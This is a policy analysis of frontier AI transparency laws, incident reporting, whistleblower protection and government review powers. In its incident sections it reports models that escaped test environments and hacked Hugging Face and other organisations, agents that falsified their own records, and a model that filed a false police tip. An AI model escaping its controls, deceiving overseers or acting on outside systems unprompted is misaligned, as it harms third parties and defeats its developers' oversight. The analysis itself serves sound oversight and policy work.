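A developer's safety framework sets out its safety promises, which apply until the company changes them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covered eight developers in November 2025 and listed frameworks for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Readers can check whether a framework has definite thresholds and compare versions to see whether the company has weakened them, but they need other evidence to tell whether the company follows the framework.

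Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe their tests, the results and the safeguards. A reader can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether the results support its conclusion. But a card describes the model only as it was at release.

In a periodic risk report, a company such as Anthropic covers its models together and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers can examine the assumptions and check whether those in earlier reports proved correct.

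Readers can compare the results in an outside evaluator's report with the developer's own. They should also check who paid for the evaluation and who approved the report's text. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer.

A developer's safety framework and system card are most useful when read together. Suppose the framework says a model can't be released until its classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests, and the system card for a released model reports 97%. Anyone who reads both can see that the company broke its own rule. If the company had promised only "strong safeguards", readers couldn't tell from the 97% figure whether it had kept its promise.

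### What the laws require

Under the three state laws and the EU's code of practice, developers publish some documents and file others confidentially with an authority. A developer can be franker in a confidential filing because competitors and attackers will not see it, but the public cannot tell whether the authority read the filing or what it concluded.

| | For the public | For an authority | Start |
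|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same, plus the redacted audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
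| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, in some cases | Full framework; report on each model before release | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

In early December 2026, therefore, only the Californian and European rules apply.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including their capability thresholds, their use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. They must review the framework at least once a year.

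Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all the required information.

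Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, developers need the agreement of the state's new AI office to use a different schedule. Journalists cannot get these summaries through a public-records request in California, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and the New York and Illinois acts contain similar exemptions.

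New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's major owners and a contact person, and the company must renew it at least every two years. It gives the state little information about safety. A more useful provision lets an office that New York legislators created add reporting and publication duties by regulation, so the state could demand more detail without passing another act.

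All three states let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators could therefore examine the removed information later. But the developer initially decides what to redact, and readers cannot check whether it has used the trade secret exception to hide an embarrassing test result.

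Illinois has gone furthest on publication. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare companies without copying figures by hand. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, they must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly also gave the state's emergency agency and attorney general access to the report, but with the same kinds of redaction, so officials may see no more of it than the public does.

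Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's requirement to publish transparency reports on new models begins. The final text sets a 2028 start for the framework and the audit, but not for these reports. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 for the reports as well. The wording favours 2027, although a large developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois did not yet require.

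In the EU, the regulator receives more information than the public. Developers that sign the code give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before its release. They publish summaries only where this helps to reduce risk, with an exception, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

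The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Such a forecast would be unusually easy to check, because readers could compare it with what later happened. If dangerous abilities repeatedly arrived earlier than a developer forecast, the public would have reason to distrust its other estimates. But the public may never see the forecast, since the code guarantees summaries at most.

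### Turning a claim into something readers can check

A developer might write in a system card, "We tested our model extensively, and its safeguards are robust against misuse." No result could show this to be false, because the developer hasn't said what it tested or what "robust" means.

A checkable version might read: "On 3 November an outside laboratory sent 100 harmful hacking requests, once each, to version 4.1 with its standard safeguards. The model refused 83. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. Two people graded every answer, and we paid the laboratory." Another tester could repeat the test and get a different result. This version also makes clear that the model helped with 17 of the requests, which the vague version left out.

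The Canadian guide's confidence interval for a score of 83 out of 100 shows roughly how far the result might move with a different set of similar questions. If a rival model scored 87, its interval would be about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap so much that the four-point difference could easily be chance, so a league table that ranked the rival higher after 100 requests would mostly reflect chance. Each company would need to test a little over 600 separate requests before a gap of that size became statistically significant.

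The laboratory should not publish the requests if they would help attackers. Publishing them would also let developers train their next model on them, which would ruin the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends explaining how the evaluator built and checked such a dataset, perhaps with harmless examples, and sharing sensitive details only with trusted parties. Readers would still learn what the score means, and a second laboratory could confirm the score.

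Legislators have been inconsistent about how much precision to require. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the enacted version requires them to describe how they "approach" the listed topics. A developer could probably do that with vague sentences like the one above. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle much the same list. None of the three states requires them to report a sample size, a confidence interval or the exact version tested.

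### How publication is supposed to change behaviour

The usual argument for disclosure is that a company will behave better if outsiders can see what it does. Disclosure has this effect only if what the company publishes is true, outsiders can understand and compare it, someone acts on it, and the company cares about that response. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

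State law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Both conditions must be met, so a sincere executive who ignored obvious evidence would still be at risk.

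Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a published document leaves a record that regulators can use later. I give this argument less weight than they do.

A developer's public statement can be shown to be false only if someone later obtains evidence that contradicts it, and most of that evidence stays inside the company. Leaving something out is also safer for a developer than lying about it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, so the state relies largely on investigations and on employees who come forward.

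Companies are difficult to compare even when they tell the truth, because some disclose much more than others. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about how they built their models, the models themselves, and how the models were used. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release.

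The fall does not prove that every company became more secretive, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Also, the index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by carefully documenting a dangerous model. The points it earns for disclosing training data are little evidence that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

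*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to testing what companies do. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for eight commitments that companies began making in 2023, then looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

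A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that had excellent security but never described it would score the same as one with none. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company can disclose that an outside firm tested its defences, and when, without explaining how to get past them. If it discloses nothing, the public has no reason to believe it kept the promise.

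Someone also has to read the documents and respond to them. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue over a missing report or a breach of a developer's framework. New York's act also gives private citizens no right to sue. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the AI Office had too few staff and called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. An authority without staff to question the hundreds of pages it receives about each model is a poor substitute for public scrutiny.

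Public readers sometimes change what a company does, as they did when Anthropic disclosed its plan to secretly give worse answers to suspected rivals. All four conditions held in that case, partly because the plan was easy to understand and affected paying customers. A weak test for biological misuse is harder to explain and may not annoy any customers.

In the transparency index, the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in leading. If so, a ranking can discourage the worst secrecy but gives companies little reason to disclose more than their competitors.

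A company that must publish every fault it finds may test less so that it has fewer to report. Rules should therefore require developers to run specified tests as well as publish the results.

### Models at work inside the company

System cards are badly suited to informing the public about internal deployment because developers publish them when they release a model. Staff may have used the model for months by then, and a model that never goes on sale may never get a card. Under the New York and Illinois acts, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report.

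Even a thorough card on a released model can omit important work. For example, a company might use an internal model to test other models and maintain its training systems. That work may not belong to any one release, so it may not appear in any card, even though a fault in it could affect every model the company builds. The confidential summaries that state law requires should cover the catastrophic risks, but the laws barely specify what a summary must contain.

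In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should disclose about models that do privileged internal work. It covers the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and who is responsible for them. Recognising that companies may resist the whole list, they picked four questions to answer first:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?
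- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because its answer is a number. If a company makes 10,000 changes a month and experts review 95% of them, 500 go in without expert review. If the share reviewed falls to 80% the next quarter, that number rises to 2,000 a month, and outsiders can ask why. The figure still needs some explanation, since 500 spelling corrections matter less than one change to the code that monitors the models.

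Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A report could be short if little had changed. The public would get a general account, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. This division is sensible, but for now the proposal lets companies decide which details go in which version, and they will be tempted to put the awkward ones only in the private version.

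Companies reasonably object that a competitor could learn about a new model from figures on computing power, and might speed up its own work in response. An attacker, or a misaligned model, could also use a description of the monitoring to evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded figures or waiting before releasing some details. Developers already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic revealed that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for alignment problems before wide internal use, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

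Checking the answers is harder, because customers and independent researchers cannot try an internal model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to compare internal deployment across companies. Without such access, a company could report that experts reviewed 95% of its changes, and nobody outside would know whether the true figure was 60%.

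### Whether transparency is the right place to start

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey argues that laws requiring transparency are the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and because such laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

AI is advancing so quickly that a 2024 law requiring a particular hacking test might now require one that every new model passes easily. A duty to publish current tests and results does not go out of date in the same way. It also gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later, and it adds fairly little work for large developers, since most already write system cards.

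Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency is valuable but cannot be enough, because many facts that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and many of the rest need an expert to interpret them. For example, a developer cannot publish the design of its monitoring system for everyone to inspect, and most readers could not judge it anyway, so an auditor should assess it.

The two positions conflict only if legislators stop at transparency. Transparency works well for thresholds, test results and changes to a framework, which outsiders can read and compare, but badly for weight security and internal monitoring, where an audit can establish much more. Of the three states, only Illinois requires both transparency and audits, and its audits do not begin until 2028.

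Authorities could make confidential filings more useful to the public by publishing, for each one, the date they received it, whether they asked the developer any questions, and whether they were satisfied with the answers. This would show whether authorities were reading the filings, without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers.

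## Reporting incidents and protecting staff who speak up

When something goes wrong between scheduled filings, the authorities usually learn of it only if the developer or one of its staff tells them.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a test environment with an unnoticed route to the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a model finds that route but a monitor stops it before it reaches anyone's systems. If the model breaks into another company's systems, the event is an incident because it caused harm. Hazards and near misses are worth reporting because authorities and other developers can act on them before anyone gets hurt.

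The legal term "critical safety incident" differs from these everyday meanings because it leaves out many harmful events and includes one kind of near miss.

### What each law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
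- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour does not count.

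Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act repeat the list. According to the National Law Review, the version of the New York act that the governor first signed also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that wording.

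The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, also has four categories, but it drops the injury condition for weights and loss of control. Transformer reported in December that Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, had revised the bill, so the details here are from the July text.

| | What counts | Main deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
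| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
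| FRONTIER Act, July text | The four kinds, with no injury needed for weights or loss of control | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Commerce Department |

The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The three state laws and the federal bill also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027.

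Under New York's wording, a developer could argue that its 72 hours start only when it formally determines that an incident has occurred, which might be weeks after its engineers first suspected one. Illinois avoids this argument by counting from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

A short deadline gives the authority a warning while there is still time to act, but the developer may not yet understand what happened, so later updates matter. In all three states, a developer "may" amend its first report, so a company that learns the damage was worse than it thought has no clear duty under these provisions to correct the record. The EU code is better on this point because it requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

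### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally got around limits on their internet access, reached outside systems and compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Goyal and colleagues say SB 53 did not require the break-in to be reported, because the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour "outside of an evaluation".

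They are right about most of the act. The models plainly escaped their developer's control, but the loss-of-control clause also requires "death or bodily injury", and there is no report that anyone was hurt. The weights clause has the same requirement, so it does not apply either.

The catastrophe clause treats both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control as relevant conduct, but it applies only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. No public account describes damage anywhere near the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

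The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The act exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls, so the exemption does not apply to a test meant to measure something else, such as hacking skill. The outside investigators at OpenAI also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the agents did this to hide their actions from OpenAI, the event may meet the first half of the clause.

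The result would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain. OpenAI could argue that a break-in with limited damage is weak evidence of how likely a billion-dollar disaster is. A prosecutor could answer that a model which attacks a company unprompted and falsifies its records is exactly the kind of case the legislature meant to cover. The developer decides this first, and it has reasons to conclude that no report is required.

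Goyal and colleagues' conclusion is therefore defensible but not certain, and their reason is too broad. If developers adopt that reason, they could treat any accident during testing as exempt, even one that damages a stranger's systems.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, loss of control counts as an incident even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, though its writer notes that they are not a lawyer. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might dispute that reading for a brief escape, but could hardly do so if the model attacked another company.

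The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also seems to apply. But the main model involved was internal, and it is less clear how far the EU's duties apply to a model that its developer has not placed on the European market. In any case, the European Commission could not yet enforce those duties in July.

SB 53 gave Hugging Face a way to report the incident to the state, since it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. However, officials are only required to review reports from developers. A victim would also have to explain why the event qualified, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

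### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions.

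This is close to a pure near miss. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have wasted weeks on it or questioned an innocent person. None of the three state definitions covers it, because nobody was hurt, the model was not deceiving Anthropic about its controls, and one false tip shows little about catastrophic risk. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may also not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

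Even a broad definition of an incident would not have brought a quick report, because every American deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or learns certain facts. If a developer took 60 days to notice what its model did, California would receive the report by day 75 and Illinois by day 63. Legislators have argued over that 12-day difference but have not limited how long a developer can take to discover an incident.

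A reporting law should therefore also require developers to look for incidents. For example, it could require a developer that gives a model live internet access during a test to check the records of the model's actions on outside systems within a week. The check need not be perfect, but a developer that skipped it could no longer use ignorance as an excuse for not reporting an incident.

### How wide the trigger should be

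A law that requires incident reports only after deaths would miss earlier warnings and leave each company to discover problems for itself. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several. Google, Meta and Anthropic models also broke into outside organisations during tests, and Goyal and colleagues mention a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents. If the first developer affected had told a common authority, the others might have checked their own test environments sooner.

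Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would choose which models the act covers and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

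This would have covered far more than SB 53 does. But a new frontier model may have dangerous hacking skills simply because it is more capable than the last one, and developers already describe those skills in system cards. If every leading model triggers a report, the authority learns little from each one.

The other difficulty is the volume of reports. If five developers each filed 2,000 reports a year and an official needed four hours to assess each one, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. If 20 of the 10,000 reports contained a serious warning, staff would have to read 500 on average to find each one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the federal office under that bill would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". Such an office would probably miss serious warnings in the reports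 it received.

Broad reporting duties, like duties to publish every fault, can also discourage developers from looking for problems. SB 53's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception is useful for this reason. In Anthropic's weakened test environment, even Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in more than 50 scenarios. Requiring an urgent report for each one would punish the company for running the test.

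A better trigger would depend on where the model acted. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised action a model took on someone else's system, even if it happened during a test or no one was hurt. They would report only totals for misbehaviour that stayed inside a closed environment, unless it met the existing deception clause. The 72-hour rule would cover the Hugging Face incident and the false tip, but not the scenarios in which Mythos stayed on Anthropic's own machines.

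A reporting requirement would probably not produce more reports than anyone could handle. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs, it found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Lesser actions, such as false tips and unwanted form submissions, would add to the number, but developers could group similar ones in a single report. Theft of model weights would still need its own clause, because the thief may be a person and the theft is dangerous long before anyone is injured.

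### What aviation does with near misses

Pilots have a reason to keep quiet about a mistake that nobody noticed. American aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports.

Suppose a pilot misreads a sign and taxis onto an active runway when no other aircraft is near, then reports the mistake to NASA. A specialist reads the report and may call the pilot with questions, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. NASA then removes the pilot's name and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If several pilots describe the same confusing sign, NASA can alert the people who can replace it.

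NASA has no power to punish the pilot, and the FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake from someone else, but it will generally waive the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed within ten days, and the pilot has no recent violation.

California's SB 53 keeps frontier AI incident reports confidential but doesn't waive penalties for developers that report promptly. The state must publish yearly summaries of the reports, but it has no specific duty to warn other developers when one company reports a fault in its test environment that theirs might share.

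The aviation scheme would not be simple to copy, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report of a misread sign could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but removing OpenAI's name from a report about a break-in at a model-sharing site would do little to hide which company was involved. An AI scheme would have to describe the fault without recounting the incident, for example by warning that a certain kind of test environment can allow unintended internet access.

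A pilot also reports their own mistake and is protected personally, whereas in AI the company is usually responsible for the mistake and holds the evidence. If a waiver protected the company from every consequence, a careless developer could avoid penalties simply by reporting. A safer waiver would cover only penalties for the fault that the company promptly disclosed, and only if no outsider suffered serious harm. Staff who admit errors need separate protection against punishment by their employer.

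Voluntary reporting in aviation also works alongside compulsory investigation. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand the wreckage and records, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's consent. Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing on access in advance would speed up such investigations. That would help, but a company's agreement is weaker than a legal power to demand evidence.

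AI incidents can be easier to count than aviation incidents, because a model's actions usually leave records that a computer can search. A developer could count how often its models tried to leave a test environment, as long as the models had not altered the records. In aviation, a pilot may be the only witness to a near miss, and voluntary reports cannot give a reliable rate because nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent.

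### Who may speak up, about what, and to whom

Staff may know about a danger that their company has not reported, or that no law requires it to report. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

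SB 53 partly solves the problem by protecting staff who report danger as well as those who report lawbreaking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, follows SB 53 closely.

| | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
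| Illinois, May amendment | The same employees | Much the same | The same, plus the state emergency agency |
| European Union | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases |

California's whistleblower protection can cover more than its incident-reporting duty. For example, an OpenAI safety researcher with reasonable cause to believe that the Hugging Face break-in revealed a catastrophic danger would have been protected in telling the attorney general, even if OpenAI had no duty to file an incident report. The whistleblower chapter also covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

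But the act covers few employees. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may discover that a model has escaped without being "responsible" for managing such risks. That engineer must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so the gap that the 2024 letter described remains for most staff. An accident that might kill 20 people also falls short of the act's definition of catastrophe, which limits the concerns that staff can raise under its protection.

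The list of recipients also leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports. The general law, however, protects an employee who reports a violation to any government agency. Leaving out evaluators matters because they now work inside companies, and SB 53 does not clearly protect an employee who takes even a serious concern to one of them.

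The act gives fairly strong protection to the disclosures it does cover. A developer may not use a contract to prevent them. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up.

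Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, but an accused director does not see the accusation. A good internal channel can get a fault fixed faster than a regulator can, but it is much less useful when the directors already know about the danger and have chosen to accept it.

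New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's general labour law, which protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In the EU, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers lawbreaking, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. This answers the 2024 letter more simply than a list of protected dangers would. It may protect an engineer in San Francisco less well, because a European court would find it harder to restrain an American employer.

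Congress has not yet settled how to protect staff who report problems. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have banned retaliation against staff who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It did not require the notices and anonymous internal channels that California and Illinois require. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's incident reporting provisions, but the reporting section of its July text does not protect employees. A separate bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

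There are no official figures yet on how often people used the state channels in 2026. Individual reports in California are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first summaries of incidents and employee reports are due from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The public learned of the false tip and the details of the Hugging Face break-in outside these channels, from Anthropic's own account and the investigation that OpenAI allowed. California's summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so a low count could mean that little went wrong, that the definition was too narrow, or that staff were afraid to use the channel.

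## Government power to approve, block and penalise

The powers a legislature has given the authorities determine what they can do once they learn that a model may be dangerous. These powers differ most in who has to prove what, and when. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. If the developer needs a licence, it has to show that the model is safe enough, and the model stays off the market while the evidence is unclear. If the government has only an emergency power, officials have to show that the model is dangerous, and the developer can sell it unless they do.

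| Power | When it applies | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before or soon after release | The developer shows only that it filed the required information |
| Voluntary review | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody has to prove anything; officials can test and advise |
| Licensing | Before release | The developer shows that the model meets a standard |
| Emergency power | At any time | The government shows that a serious danger is present or close |
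| Fine | After a breach | The government shows that the developer broke a rule |
| Liability | After harm | The victim shows that the developer caused the harm and, in most cases, was careless |

In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The bill would therefore work like a licence, unless the government missed its deadline. The developer could then release the model anyway, as under a notification rule.

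### Review in the United States

Review in the United States is officially voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. It directs agencies to develop a framework for the voluntary 30-day access described earlier. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly rules out using the framework to require licences, preclearance or permits.

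The order followed a change of attitude in the administration. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so the public could not check which models it covered, what officials tested for, or what they did when a model performed badly.

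The best-known case predates the framework. In late June, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for government-approved partners.

Some critics, including the Center for American Progress, have described the system as "de facto" licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

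Legally, the critics are wrong. A company that needs a licence breaks the law if it releases a product without one, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everybody. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after Trump signed the order, and the government intervened only afterwards, which suggests that not every release needed permission.

The critics are closer to the truth about GPT-5.6. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department's directive against foreign users had led Anthropic to disable two models. OpenAI had good reason to fear similar treatment if it refused the White House, which made the request hard to decline, although nobody has shown that officials threatened the company. For that release, the government got much of what a licence would have given it.

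An informal system like this is in some ways worse for a developer than formal licensing. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no date by which officials had to decide, and no formal refusal to challenge in court. The system also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If an approved partner had misused GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have blamed the officials who approved the partner, and the officials could have replied that the release was voluntary.

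### The European Union's published powers

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the EU's powers, so developers can know in advance what action they may face. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers.

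If the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

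The act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model before release, but they do not have to wait for approval, so this is not licensing either. The Commission has to find the problem and justify its response, so under these articles it could not have limited GPT-5.6 to a list of approved partners with a phone call.

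The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It appears not to have fined a developer or taken a model off the market in the first four months, although it can request documents without a public announcement. The European system is better than the American one on paper, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission will use its powers against a large company that refuses to cooperate.

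### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to give the US government formal powers. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Representative Jay Obernolte. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

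All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ.

| | Who tests | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | Emergency orders, in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | By refusing the approval that a developer needs before release |
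| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | By blocking a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, or by an emergency order |

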